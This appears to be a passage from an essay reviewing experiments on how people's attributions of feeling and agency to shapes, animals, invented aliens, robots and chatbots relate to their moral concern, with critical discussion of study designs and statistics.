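A defender can reply that nobody needs a general concept of phenomenal consciousness to feel sorry for someone in pain. A viewer who winces for the disc needs some idea of pain or fear, but needn't have noticed that pain has something in common with seeing red. Robbins and Jack say that a person must understand what it is to feel sad before they can fully regard another as sad, but this requires only familiarity with sadness, which most people have.

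The robot experiment may help the defender. Sytsma and Machery first explained their results by *hedonic value*, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Pain is unpleasant and seeing red usually isn't, and people denied only that the robot felt pain. The phenomenal stance is also supposed to respond to hedonic value. But Sytsma later abandoned this explanation and proposed that people think of colours as properties of objects and of pains as properties of damaged bodies. People might then deny that the robot feels pain because it has no flesh, which has little to do with its inner life.

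### Wyrwa's affective stance

Wyrwa's other objections don't depend on the folk concept. One is that the theory's supporters confuse being conscious with having emotions. Seeing a grey wall is a conscious experience, but nobody feels sympathy for a person because they are looking at one. Some emotional states, meanwhile, may not be conscious. Gough, who is more sympathetic to the theory, also doubts that Robbins and Jack use "phenomenal consciousness" in the same sense as other philosophers.

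This objection seems right, and the best response is probably to narrow the claim. Robbins and Jack already describe the phenomenal stance mainly in terms of pleasure and distress. If it covers only states that feel good or bad, the grey wall is no longer a problem.

Another objection is that attributing conscious states to a thing changes how people see it both as a moral agent and as a moral patient. Viewers who think the large triangle *enjoys* hitting the small one will presumably blame it more. In Wyrwa's experiments, some attributions of conscious states lowered a thing's perceived moral patiency. This contradicts the simple version of the theory, that people care more about others' welfare the more phenomenal states they attribute to them.

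How much this finding damages the theory depends on which attributed states lowered concern. A fall caused by attributing pleasure in another's suffering would be easy to explain, since people may withdraw sympathy from a cruel being while still believing that it feels. A fall caused by attributing perception or thought would show that consciousness in general doesn't raise concern, which the narrower version of the theory already accepts. Only a fall caused by attributing ordinary pain or fear would be hard for the theory to explain. Even then, a defender can reply that the original argument makes regarding a thing as a subject *necessary* for concern, which doesn't imply that attributing more experiences to it increases concern.

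Wyrwa's affective stance instead ties perceived moral patiency to the emotions and moods that people attribute. If the phenomenal stance is limited to good and bad feelings, the two proposals agree about most cases. Both predict that viewers will care about a disc if it seems terrified, but not merely because it seems able to see the colour of the triangle.

They could still differ over unconscious emotions. Suppose viewers are told that the disc has an entirely unconscious fear that makes it flee, hide and avoid the triangle afterwards. Viewers should still feel some concern for the disc if their concern depends on the emotion, but that concern should mostly disappear if it depends on the feeling. But viewers might find the description hard to accept and imagine a feeling anyway when they see the disc run for the door.

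## Which attributed mental states raise moral concern?

Psychologists have mostly studied which mental states raise moral concern by asking about people, animals and imaginary creatures rather than moving shapes. In most of these studies, moral concern is more closely linked to the capacity to feel than to the capacity to plan. But people also give weight to intelligence, fine perception and whether a creature is dangerous. Some of their moral judgements may not depend on the creature's mind.

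### The survey behind agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, derived the dimensions of agency and experience from people's comparisons of 13 characters. These were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot called Kismet, and the respondent. In each online survey, respondents answered one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, or about 100 per question.

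The researchers averaged each character's scores on each capacity and looked at which capacities went together. Characters that scored high on fear, for example, usually scored high on pain too. They then used factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying dimensions that could account for such correlations, and found two. The first explained 88% of the variation and the second 8%. So the characters mostly fell along a single line, from having almost no mind to having an adult human one. The second dimension was needed for a few exceptions, such as God, whom people saw as high in agency but low in experience.

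The researchers then rotated the dimensions, redrawing the two axes so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one axis and as far as possible from the other. They attribute the 88% to experience, but that figure describes the first dimension before rotation. Gray and colleagues also published a table of loadings, which are the correlations of each capacity with each rotated dimension. These loadings imply that experience and agency explain about 48% each.

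In the survey, some capacities belong clearly to one dimension. Hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control shows nearly the reverse. Desire loads heavily on both (0.76 on experience and 0.64 on agency), as does consciousness (0.71 and 0.69). A viewer who says that a disc wants to get out is therefore attributing a state that does not belong clearly to either dimension.

Two of the personal judgements separated the dimensions well. One survey asked which character it would be more painful for the respondent to harm. Another asked which would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. These are the correlations across the 13 characters:

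| | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| More painful to harm | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| More deserving of punishment | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The surveys were mostly answered by different people, so the pattern can't come from individuals keeping their own answers consistent. However, 13 characters are very few for a correlation. If we treat them as a random sample of beings, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.26 between agency and reluctance to harm runs from about −0.34 to 0.71, so the link could be substantial.

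Agency played a larger part in the other personal judgements. People also said which character they would save from destruction and which they would make happy, and their answers correlated with both experience and agency. Across these two questions and the ones about liking and having a soul, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.72. Wanting to save a being or make it happy is at least as good a sign of moral concern as finding it painful to harm that being, which may partly reflect squeamishness. So even in this survey, experience was clearly the stronger correlate for only one of the three questions closest to moral concern.

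### Intelligence and danger

The survey can't show whether agency matters in its own right, because most of the characters that can plan can also suffer. Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, draw on a series of experiments to argue that it does, and that ordinary people use experience and agency as independent cues to moral standing. If so, making a creature cleverer should raise its standing even if everyone already agrees about how much pain it can feel.

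Sytsma and Machery think philosophers have divided into two traditions because each tradition has taken up one of the two cues that people ordinarily combine. Phelan and Waytz (2012) give examples of each in *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection*. Peter Singer holds that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests, while Kant's followers base moral duty on rational agency.

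However, they use "agency" to mean the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life, which is much more than the intentional stance requires. A disc that keeps moving toward a door has a goal, but it hardly has a way of life, so evidence that people value intelligence doesn't show that they will care about everything that seems to want something.

Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Cruel nature*, add a third influence, which they call *harmfulness*. A harmful creature, in their sense, has a disposition to hurt others. They argue that this matters as much to its moral standing as its intelligence or its capacity to suffer, and sometimes more. They ran four online studies with American respondents, which Faunalytics' *Cruel Nature*, a summary for animal advocates, describes:

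- In the first, people judged photographs of real animals, both wild and domesticated.
- In the second, they read about an alien species with various traits, some of them harmful.
- The third asked about a stray dog in the respondent's neighbourhood.
- The fourth also concerned a stray dog, and described how it behaved towards people and towards other dogs.

The first two studies found that harmfulness lowered moral standing independently of intelligence and the capacity to suffer. In the third, the dog's standing depended on its harmful disposition rather than its ability to act on it. The fourth study suggests that harmfulness lowered standing "primarily via a speciesist concern for human welfare", as Piazza and colleagues put it.

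This last result makes it harder to apply the research to shapes. The large triangle in the 1944 film harms a small triangle and a disc, but none of the three shapes threatens the viewer or any other human being. If people withdraw concern from a dangerous animal because it might bite them, they have no such reason to withdraw it from the large triangle. They may have a similar reason if they see all three shapes as people, because the large triangle then seems dangerous to people in the story.

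*Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing*, a review of research by psychologists and philosophers, names the capacity to suffer, intelligence or autonomy, and a being's disposition as the main influences on moral standing. Only the capacity to suffer is close to what Robbins and Jack mean by the phenomenal stance. Their theory can allow for the other two if they only strengthen or weaken a concern that already depends on seeing the being as a subject of experience. It would count against the theory if people felt moral concern for an intelligent creature that they firmly believed could feel nothing.

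### Aliens in a fire

People already have opinions about dogs and frogs, and these may affect their answers whatever an experimenter tells them. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues avoided this in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* by inventing aliens. They took the idea from Piazza and Loughnan (2016), who had found that people were more likely to object to eating an animal or an alien if told it was intelligent.

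Mazor and colleagues ran three experiments with 652 English-speaking adults in all. Participants read about pairs of alien species that were alike except in one or two respects. In one pair, for example, both species could see, but only one could tell apart very similar shades of red. Participants then imagined that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that they could save only one group. They also rated how conscious each species was on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers deliberately did not define "conscious".

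The number of aliens in the fire followed a *between-subject staircase*, in which each participant's choice sets the numbers for the next participant. The group with the special feature always had ten members. The other group also had ten for the first participant. For the second, it had eleven if the first participant had saved the aliens with the feature, and nine if the first had saved those without it.

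The number of aliens without the feature rises as long as most people save those with it. As it rises, saving the aliens with the feature means letting more of the others die, so fewer people do it, and the number eventually hovers around the point where people split evenly. If that point is 15, then 15 lives without the feature weigh about as much as ten with it. People don't have to state an exchange rate, which most would find hard.

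The number describes the group, not each person in it. Suppose a quarter of participants always save whichever group is larger. The staircase would then settle where two thirds of the remaining participants, or half of all participants, save the ten aliens with the feature. The final number would therefore understate how highly most of the remaining participants value the feature.

The first experiment had only 50 participants, in five chains of ten, which was too few for the numbers to settle. It tested five aspects of consciousness from research on animals and three bodily features. In the second, 212 people formed two chains, and the researchers described what the aliens did without saying what scientists concluded from it. These were the average numbers after the first ten steps:

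| What only one species does or has | Number of the others equal to ten of that species |
|---|---|
| Tells very similar objects apart, such as two shades of red | 16.2 |
| Learns to connect a light with a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Removes dirt from its forehead after seeing it in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has DNA made of the same four bases as human DNA | 12.2 |
| Has its eyes side by side rather than one above the other | 11.1 |
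| Has red blood rather than yellow | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs rather than five | 10.1 |
| Tries to hide when someone catches it stealing | 9.7 |

The third experiment was a preregistered repeat of the second, with 390 people in three chains. All the numbers were reliably above ten except those for limbs and hiding.

The two features at the top of the table are signs of visual awareness and have no obvious connection with suffering. It is surprising that participants valued a life about one and a half times as much when the creature could tell two reds apart. They may have treated this ability as a sign of a richer inner life in general, or of a more advanced creature, which would make it partly a cue to agency.

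Emotion had less effect than one might expect, but this was not a strong test of it. In the first experiment, aliens with a more complex emotional life reached 12.0, while those with richer vision reached 14.4. But both species in the emotion pair had good and bad moods, liked sweet berries and disliked the cold. They differed only in subtler ways, such as whether they would put up with uncomfortable cold to get sweeter berries. The experiment therefore did not compare a creature that can suffer with one that can't, so the modest effect of emotion doesn't count against the idea that suffering matters most.

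### Why self-awareness counted for less

In the second and third experiments, an alien's ability to recognise itself in a mirror raised its consciousness rating more than any other feature did, but it had less effect on rescue than the ability to tell shades of red apart. Hiding after a theft also raised consciousness ratings, by about eight points in the second experiment, but did not make people more likely to save the aliens.

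For the six features unrelated to self-awareness, a feature's effect on consciousness ratings predicted its effect on rescue almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 in both experiments. When Mazor and colleagues included the mirror and the hiding, the correlation fell to 0.73 in the second experiment and 0.69 in the third. These are correlations between averages for a handful of features, so we can infer little from them about how closely the two judgements are related in any one person.

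Mazor and colleagues see the result as closer to Bentham and Mill, who based moral status on the capacity to suffer, than to Kant, who based it on self-awareness. They do not test why self-awareness counted for less. One possible explanation is that many participants took "conscious", which nobody had defined, to mean something like "self-aware". An alien that recognises itself would then get a high consciousness rating without seeming any easier to hurt.

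Both species in that pair sometimes stole food, but an alien that hides when caught also seems to know that it has done wrong, which makes it look more like a moral agent and perhaps sly. Seeming dishonest may have cancelled any moral standing the alien gained by seeming conscious, much as the harmful animals in Piazza and colleagues' work lost standing. In Wyrwa's experiments, attributing some conscious states to a thing also lowered its perceived moral patiency. The dishonesty explanation doesn't apply to the mirror case, since wiping one's forehead isn't dishonest.

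The experiments show that the descriptions caused differences in whom people saved, because each pair of species was otherwise the same and the researchers varied which name went with which species. This doesn't establish that beliefs about consciousness were the reason. For example, human-like DNA raised both the consciousness ratings and the number of aliens saved, and the people who saved the human-like aliens were the ones who thought them more conscious. But in a further preregistered experiment, Mazor and colleagues found no evidence that beliefs about consciousness explained why human-like biology affected moral status. People may simply favour creatures made like themselves.

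### Other countries and individual differences

Most participants in the 2007 survey were white, and 70% were Christian, so they may not represent people in general. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, tested the link in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. The 1,255 participants, aged 18 to 74, came from Toloka, an online platform. In all six countries, a being's moral standing was most strongly related to its perceived *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

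This is the best evidence that attributed experience is the strongest predictor of moral concern in many places, including outside the West. The evidence is correlational, and experience could be the strongest predictor without being the only one, so the result is compatible with Sytsma and Machery's two cues. People who take online surveys may also be more alike across countries than the general populations are.

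Hirschhorn and colleagues studied individual people's reasoning more directly, surveying a main sample of 1,143 people and a separate follow-up sample of 350. They asked participants outright how consciousness and moral status are related, gave them moral dilemmas, and asked which of various beings have consciousness and which have moral status.

Participants granted moral status to some things without consciousness and denied it to some beings they considered conscious. Hirschhorn and colleagues conclude that people treat consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status. For example, someone might think a fly is dimly aware and still swat it without hesitation.

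Participants also fell into groups with different patterns of decisions, and their personal backgrounds predicted their group. Reporting only an average can hide such differences. If half the viewers of a film care about any shape that seems to feel and the other half care about none, the average will look as if everyone cares a little.

### Judgements that a mind may not explain

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, make a stronger claim than the 2007 survey did. They argue that moral judgement is rooted in a mental template of two minds, an agent who acts intentionally and a patient who suffers. On this view, what people think about a being's moral status follows from what they think about its mind.

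LaTourelle (2022) tests this view and rejects it in *Murdering and Murderable Minds*, a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University. The experiments compared the agency and experience people saw in killers and victims with their judgements of the killing, such as whether it was murder and whether it wronged the victim. People rated the minds of beings that included men, androids, bears and trees. LaTourelle concludes that mind attribution can't explain some important moral intuitions, including those about one person killing another without justification.

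The ordinary use of "murder" shows how this could be so. Most people think bears feel pain, and many would hate to see one shot, but few would call the hunter a murderer. A bear that kills a hiker isn't a murderer either. Someone who became convinced that bears suffer exactly as people do might want hunters to stop, but still not call them murderers.

LaTourelle describes moral status as membership in a class. Moral rules bind some beings and protect some, and people have to judge which beings belong in each class. The dissertation explores the idea that people are born with a mental template for beings that count morally and learn which beings fit it. Having a mind might then be one of several signs that a being belongs.

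A defender of the mind-based view can answer that murder is partly a legal category with boundaries set by custom, so the fact that killing a bear isn't murder doesn't show that sympathy for the bear depends on anything besides its mind. This seems a good answer about sympathy, but it is a weaker one about wrongness in general. As Phelan and Waytz point out, pollution can seem wrong because it damages the environment, even though the environment feels nothing.

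LaTourelle's argument suggests that a social reading could make viewers care about a moving shape even if they don't see its goals or feelings as the reason. If viewers take the disc to be a person, they may directly apply the rules that protect people. An experimenter could test this by calling the disc a person for one group and an animal for another, with descriptions chosen so that both groups give it the same ratings for pain and intelligence. If the "person" group still minded more when the triangle crushed the disc, the category itself would account for some of their concern.

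### A planning, a frightened and a harmless triangle

Suppose three groups of viewers watch the same film, in which a large square moves towards a small triangle trapped in a corner. One group hears that the triangle is working out a plan, another that it is frightened, and a third that it has never hurt anyone. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so any ranking of the three descriptions by how much moral concern they raise is a prediction based on extending results about animals and aliens to figures that viewers know aren't alive.

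The frightened triangle should attract the most concern. In the 2007 survey, fear had one of the highest loadings on experience (0.93), and experience correlated with reluctance to harm far more closely than agency did. Results from six countries support the same prediction. There is also reason to expect a larger effect than these surveys suggest, because they asked what a being is *capable* of feeling. A calm dog has the same capacity for fear as a terrified one, but most people would feel more concern for the terrified dog. A viewer who hears that the triangle is frightened learns both that it can feel fear and that it needs help now.

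The planning triangle should come second. Sytsma and Machery's theory implies that viewers will feel more concern for it than for a triangle that merely drifts into the corner. Viewers may also admire it, and their admiration could be mistaken for concern if they are asked only whether they hope it escapes. Its rank probably depends on the measure. It should rank lower when viewers say how much they would mind harming it, and higher when they choose which figure to save from destruction, since that choice correlated with agency as well as experience in the 2007 survey. If the planning triangle later hits someone, viewers should also give it more of the blame.

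The harmless triangle is the hardest to rank. A good disposition protects a being's moral standing, but something can be harmless and have nothing to lose, like a parked car. The harmless triangle should therefore attract less concern than either of the others, unless viewers assume that a gentle creature must also have feelings. Harmlessness should matter more when combined with fear. Viewers will probably feel the most concern for a triangle that is both frightened and harmless. They will probably feel less for a frightened bully, though perhaps not much less, because the bully has never threatened a human being.

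To test for such combinations, the experimenter would have to vary the three descriptions independently, so that some viewers hear about a frightened triangle with a plan, others about a frightened triangle that has hurt someone, and so on. Since each description can be present or absent, this takes eight groups. Giving each group only one description would not be enough, because viewers who hear about a plan may imagine that the triangle is also frightened.

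Suppose one triangle stops only at doors of a particular shade of red and ignores slightly darker ones, while another wipes off a spot after passing a mirror. Mazor and colleagues' results suggest that viewers would rate the second triangle as more conscious but care more about the first. If viewers cared more about the first even though they thought neither could feel pain, suffering would not be the only experience that raises concern.

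## Can moral concern come first and the attribution of a mind follow?

Moral concern can probably come before the attribution of a mind, at least for things that people initially think have little or no mind. Theriault and Young explain concern by the emotional experience that people attribute to others, so on their account a viewer sees terror in the disc and then feels sorry for it. But in some experiments, making people more concerned about a thing, or having somebody harm it, led them to see more mind in it. Later results with robots are mixed. The closest experiment with moving shapes measured how viewers described the figures, but not whether they cared about them.

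### Experiments in both directions

In 2012 the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology* published a special issue on how moral thinking relates to consciousness. In their introduction, Phelan and Waytz sorted many of its papers by the direction of the link. Sytsma and Machery went from mind to morality, treating experience and agency as cues to moral standing. Others went from morality to mind. Jack and Robbins returned to the phenomenal stance, which they had proposed six years earlier, and argued with support from four studies that the link runs in both directions.

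In the first two studies, Jack and Robbins varied what they told people about a creature's mental capacities and measured moral concern. Concern depended mainly on descriptions of experience, such as feelings and conscious awareness, rather than agency, such as thoughts and free will. In the other two, they varied moral concern and measured how much mind people attributed. Greater concern led people to attribute more mind, and the effect was larger for experience than for agency.

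Experience therefore has a stronger link with concern than agency does in both directions, though agency also has some effect. The two are hard to compare, because a description of pain might raise concern more than a description of planning simply by being more vivid. Still, these studies go further than surveys that only correlate ratings of mind with ratings of concern, because the researchers changed one and observed the effect on the other.

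Descriptions of animals have similar effects. People's views on eating or harming an animal change most when they learn that it has complex emotions such as nostalgia, shares food, feels others' pain, searches for dead relatives or can feel pain itself. The size of the change corresponds to how much the information alters people's beliefs about the animal's capacity to feel, not to think.

Eating meat is an everyday example of the opposite direction. In experiments by Loughnan and colleagues (2010) and Bastian and colleagues (2012), expecting to eat beef indirectly affected how much capacity for suffering people attributed to cows. People who expected to eat meat also showed less concern for animals than people who expected to eat nuts. These effects did not require new information about cows. However, people about to eat beef have a motive to think that cows suffer little, a kind of motive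 that film viewers do not have when they judge a disc.

### The harm-made mind

PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* (2013) describes five studies by the psychologists Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner. In one, people read about a nurse and a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Those who read that the nurse had deliberately unplugged the patient's food supply attributed more mind to the patient than those who read that she had done her job satisfactorily. Harm also led people to attribute more mind to a corpse and to George, a "highly complex social robot" that a scientist had stabbed with a scalpel.

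Psychologists call this effect the *harm-made mind*. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) summarises the usual explanation, which builds on the two-mind template of agent and patient. When a story gives only the agent a mind, readers attribute one to the patient too. As Ward put it, people sense that something wrong is happening, so "someone must be there to receive that wrong".

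If this is right, viewers of the 1944 film who have decided that the large triangle is a bully might look for a victim, and this might make the disc seem more frightened. The disc's apparent fear would then come partly from the judgement about the triangle, not just from how the disc moves.

The triangle's apparent intentions might also depend on a moral judgement. Phelan and Waytz describe a proposal by Eric Mandelbaum and David Ripley that people unconsciously believe some agent is responsible for every broken norm. If there is no obvious culprit, people may attribute agency to a spirit, God or an inanimate object. A viewer who thinks something wrong has happened to the disc could therefore be quicker to see the triangle as having done it on purpose. In that case, even the intentional stance would sometimes follow from a moral reaction.

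Ward and colleagues' results don't establish that *concern* creates a mind, because their stories varied harm, and a reader can condemn the nurse without feeling much for the patient. Readers could also reasonably infer from the story about George that this robot can feel a scalpel, since using one on it makes more sense if it can. That explanation doesn't work for the corpse, which presumably can't feel a scalpel.

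The explanation only requires people to see a harmed victim as able to suffer, but harm also led them to attribute hunger, self-control and planning to the victim. Perhaps readers who start to think of George as someone attribute other mental capacities to him as well.

Harm had the opposite effect on a victim who clearly had a mind already. One group read that a woman called Sharon was physically abused by her boss, and another read that the boss behaved normally. The first group thought she had less mind, including less ability to feel pain. A ceiling on the ratings could explain why Sharon's didn't rise, but not why they fell. Ward and colleagues connect the fall with dehumanisation, seeing a victim as less than fully human.

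It isn't obvious whether viewers would treat a disc like George or like Sharon. Seeing the disc harmed might lead them to attribute more of a mind to it if the experimenter calls the figures shapes, but less if the experimenter says they stand for children.

Harm could also have both effects on the same victim. For example, it might raise concern by 1 point because the victim seems to be in pain, and lower it by 0.8 points because the victim seems less of a person. An experimenter who measured only concern would find an increase of 0.2 points and might conclude that harm hardly matters. Asking separately about pain and personhood would help reveal both effects.

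### Robots that people hit

Küster and colleagues used YouTube videos of real robots to look for the harm-made mind effect. They showed 160 people one video each, of the humanoid robot Atlas, the dog-like robot Spot, or a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Atlas and Spot, both made by Boston Dynamics, appeared in two videos each. In one, the robot showed what it could do. In the other, a person hurt it while it tried to carry out a task, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. The Roomba served as a comparison for other questions.

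Viewers rated the robot's capacity for pain, experience, agency and consciousness, and how far it deserved compassion, fairness and protection from harm. Küster and colleagues had expected harm to raise the ratings of mind, especially for Atlas, but overall it did not (*p* = 0.65). Viewers rated Spot as less conscious in the video where a person hurt it.

Viewers thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection when they had seen someone hurt it, but the harm did not reliably change how conscious they thought it was. Küster and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that people can grant a robot moral status because of how it relates to them, without first deciding that it is conscious.

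The videos differed in more ways than harm, though. In the harmful video, Spot was kicked. In the harmless one, it opened a door, which few viewers would expect of a robot dog, and Küster and colleagues think this probably made the robot seem more conscious. A fairer comparison would show Spot doing the same thing in both videos.

The test was also fairly small. The analysis of mind and harm included 129 viewers, about 32 per video, so it would often have missed an average effect of harm smaller than about half a standard deviation.

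The results may also differ from Ward's because viewers saw engineers testing a machine, while Ward's readers learned that a nurse had deliberately deprived a patient of food. On a scale from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 7 ("definitely right"), viewers rated the treatment of Atlas 3.1 on average and the treatment of Spot 3.9, both close to the midpoint of 4. If few viewers thought anyone was doing wrong, then according to the two-minds explanation, they had little reason to look for a suffering victim. Swiderska and Küster (2018) did find the harm-made mind in robots in earlier work, so the effect may depend on how wrong the harm seems.

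### Shapes that help and hinder

In *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020) tested whether harm changes how people describe moving shapes. In their second study, 92 people, most of them Dutch, watched 15 short films online. In ten of the films, a square tried to do something, such as get out of a box, climb a staircase or sort objects. A circle helped it in five of these, and a pentagon stopped it in the other five. In the remaining five films, the shapes moved at random.

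After each film, viewers described what they had seen. The researchers counted the words that attributed a human-like mind to the shapes, including words for emotions and intentions, human actions such as giving a high five, and relationships such as friends or enemies. These words made up about 7% of the descriptions of harming films, 5% for helping films and almost none for random ones. The difference between harming and helping films was about two percentage points (95% confidence interval one to three), or a little under half a standard deviation.

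The first study found a similar difference in the stories people wrote about the shapes. Sixteen people used an average of 5.0 mental-state words for harming films and 3.5 for helping films. Brain scans gave weaker evidence that harm has an effect when the films show only shapes. Harris and colleagues measured the response of the striatum, a region that responds when predictions turn out wrong. It tended to respond more to harming than to helping when the films used computer-generated faces or invented objects called greebles, but not when they used plain shapes following the same paths.

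The descriptions seem to support the harm-made mind, but Harris and colleagues didn't count words about the victim and the aggressor separately. "The pentagon is mean" and "the square is sad" would both raise the same total. Most of the extra words might therefore describe the pentagon, the aggressor, and would not show whether harm makes a victim seem more able to feel. Harris and colleagues suggest that later studies analyze the two figures separately.

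Some of the extra words may just reflect how people describe hindering. A viewer can write "the circle pushed the square up the stairs" without mentioning a mind, but a natural way to explain that the pentagon is in the way is to say that the square *wants* to go up. This would be an effect of the intentional stance, and the word count doesn't distinguish it from an increase in words for feelings. The figures' appearance may also have contributed, because the pentagon always hindered and the circle always helped. Kenward and colleagues' warning about angular shapes applies here too.

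Harris and colleagues did not ask whether viewers felt sorry for the square. They argue that people can attribute a mind to a thing while believing it isn't human, and that this belief keeps it "beyond the boundaries of moral protection". If they are right, harm could make viewers talk more about minds without making them care more. Stopping a square from sorting triangles is also a very mild harm, so a film in which the pentagon crushes the square might produce a different result.

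The study's finding about prediction is weaker than it sounds. Viewers rated how likely the shapes were to help or hinder in future, from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 2.68 after helping films and 2.62 after harming ones. Harris and colleagues present this as the opposite of the pattern in the descriptions, but the difference is only 0.06 points. Viewers also don't need to attribute a mind to a shape to expect it to do the same thing again, just as people expect a faulty lift to get stuck again.

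Helping a thing, like harming it, may make it seem to have a mind. Harris and colleagues cite work by Tanibe and colleagues (2017) in which people anthropomorphised a non-human agent more when someone helped it, but only if they took the helper's perspective. The effect may depend on somebody treating the thing as if its welfare counted, or as if it could be hurt.

### Loneliness and the need for connection

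A need for social connection might also drive people to attribute feelings to things. Ida Halgren argues for this in a proposal described by Phelan and Waytz, which distinguishes two modes. In a "doing-mode", a person is busy with a task and may need to know what others intend, but not what they feel. In an "interactive mode", a person is engaged with others, and understanding their feelings becomes important. On this view, two people could see different amounts of fear in the same disc because one of them is lonelier.

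Epley and colleagues (2008) used film clips to make some people feel lonely and others afraid. Only loneliness led people to attribute more mind, so the effect doesn't come from unpleasant moods in general. In a study by Waytz and Epley (2012), people who had thought about Thanksgiving dinner with their family scored higher on measures of dehumanisation. This fits the idea that feeling connected reduces the need to find minds elsewhere. But thinking about one's family could also make outsiders seem more distant, whether or not it satisfies a need.

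Many studies of social influences on mind attribution don't separate feelings from agency, so they are better evidence that social needs affect how much mind people attribute than that they affect the attribution of feelings in particular.

Harris and colleagues tested whether loneliness affects how people describe moving shapes. Before the films, viewers filled in a personality questionnaire and got a made-up result. The researchers told some that they would probably end up alone later in life, and others that they would always have people who cared about them. The first group reported fewer positive feelings afterwards (3.26 against 4.06 on a five-point scale). But it used no more mind-related words about the shapes than the second group, and the difference between harming and helping films was about the same in both groups.

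This is modest evidence against the proposal. The groups had 44 and 48 people, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Being told that one will be lonely in future may also differ from being lonely now. The word count also combined goals with feelings, so if lonely viewers wrote "the square is sad" where others wrote "the square wants to get out", the total might stay the same even if Halgren's proposal was correct.

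### What this does to the evidence for the phenomenal stance

If viewers who see more suffering in the disc also care more about it, the phenomenal stance could explain why. But the harm in the film may instead have produced both responses, without either affecting the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the resulting correlation could be. Half the viewers see the triangle crush the disc, and half see a harmless version. The crushing raises average ratings of both concern and suffering by 2 points. Among viewers of the same version, the two ratings are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. Across all the viewers, the difference between the films then adds 1 to the variance of each rating, making it 2, and gives the two ratings a covariance of 1. The correlation is therefore

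1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5.

That would look like good evidence for the phenomenal stance, although nobody in the example cares about the disc *because* they think it is suffering. Comparing only people who saw the same film would remove this correlation. But in a real study, some viewers might find the crushing more violent than others, and this could again raise both ratings.

If the link goes both ways, harm also makes it harder to estimate how strong each direction is. The two effects can be written as

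suffering = *s* + *a* × concern

concern = *c* + *b* × suffering.

Here *s* and *c* are the answers the viewer would give from the film and instructions alone. The number *b* is how much concern rises for each point of perceived suffering, and *a* is how much perceived suffering rises for each point of concern. If the phenomenal stance theory is right, *b* is above zero, and if concern can come first, *a* is above zero.

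Let *a* and *b* both be 0.5. If an instruction raises *s* by 1 and leaves *c* alone, perceived suffering rises by 1.33 points and concern by 0.67. Dividing the rise in concern by the rise in perceived suffering gives 0.5, the correct value of *b*. But a harmful film may raise both *s* and *c* by 1. Perceived suffering and concern then each rise by 2 points, and the same division gives 1, twice the true value. Even if *b* were zero, perceived suffering would rise by 1.5 points and concern by 1, so perceived suffering would still appear to cause concern.

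An experimenter can avoid this by showing everyone the same film but telling only some viewers that the disc feels pain. To measure the opposite effect, the experimenter has to raise concern without giving any information about the disc's mind. The experimenter could ask a random half of the viewers to look after the disc in a simple game, for instance by steering it around obstacles. The other half could steer it through the same course as a test of skill, so that both groups pay it similar attention. Everyone would then say how much pain the disc can feel. If the caretakers attributed more pain to it, and a separate measure confirmed that they cared more about it, that would be good evidence that concern can come first.

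Such a result would not refute Robbins and Jack's original argument that people must regard a thing as a subject of experience in order to feel concern for it. A viewer might notice a hint of fear in the disc, feel sorry for it, and then see more fear. To contradict the argument, viewers would have to feel concern for something while attributing no feeling to it. Viewers' response to Atlas comes closest, because seeing the robot harmed made them more protective of it without reliably making them think it more capable of pain or experience. But they may have attributed some feeling to Atlas in both videos, and a small amount could be enough for concern.

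## When do these effects extend to robots and chatbots?

A robot gives people many of the same cues as a moving shape. It starts to move without a push, turns towards things and seems to be trying to reach them. A chatbot doesn't visibly move, but it can produce sentences about its hopes and fears. People know that engineers built both, which probably makes them more reluctant to attribute feelings to them. Calling the triangles in a film robots instead of humans had the same effect.

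### Language in place of movement

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares people's responses to chatbots with those of Heider and Simmel's viewers. People normally use language to express what they think and feel, so fluent and emotional sentences suggest that someone is behind them. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The effect predates large language models. Users read understanding and empathy into ELIZA, an early chatbot that gave only superficial signs of either.

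Language may change how people come to attribute feelings. Viewers judge that a disc is afraid mostly from its attempts to get away, so they attribute a goal to it before a feeling. A chatbot can produce the words "I'm frightened" without seeming to pursue any goal. People might therefore take the phenomenal stance towards a chatbot more directly than towards a disc. But the words are weak evidence of fear, because a program that has learned from human writing could produce them whether or not it felt anything.

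Freire and colleagues think people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know they are talking to a computer. This would be similar to how viewers see a fight between shapes they know are cardboard. The possibility makes questionnaires hard to interpret. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites evidence that people's indirect responses to robots, such as their predictions of what a robot will do, mostly don't match what they say about its mind when asked. Only indirect signs that people saw emotions in the robot matched their explicit answers.

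### Do people take the intentional stance towards robots?

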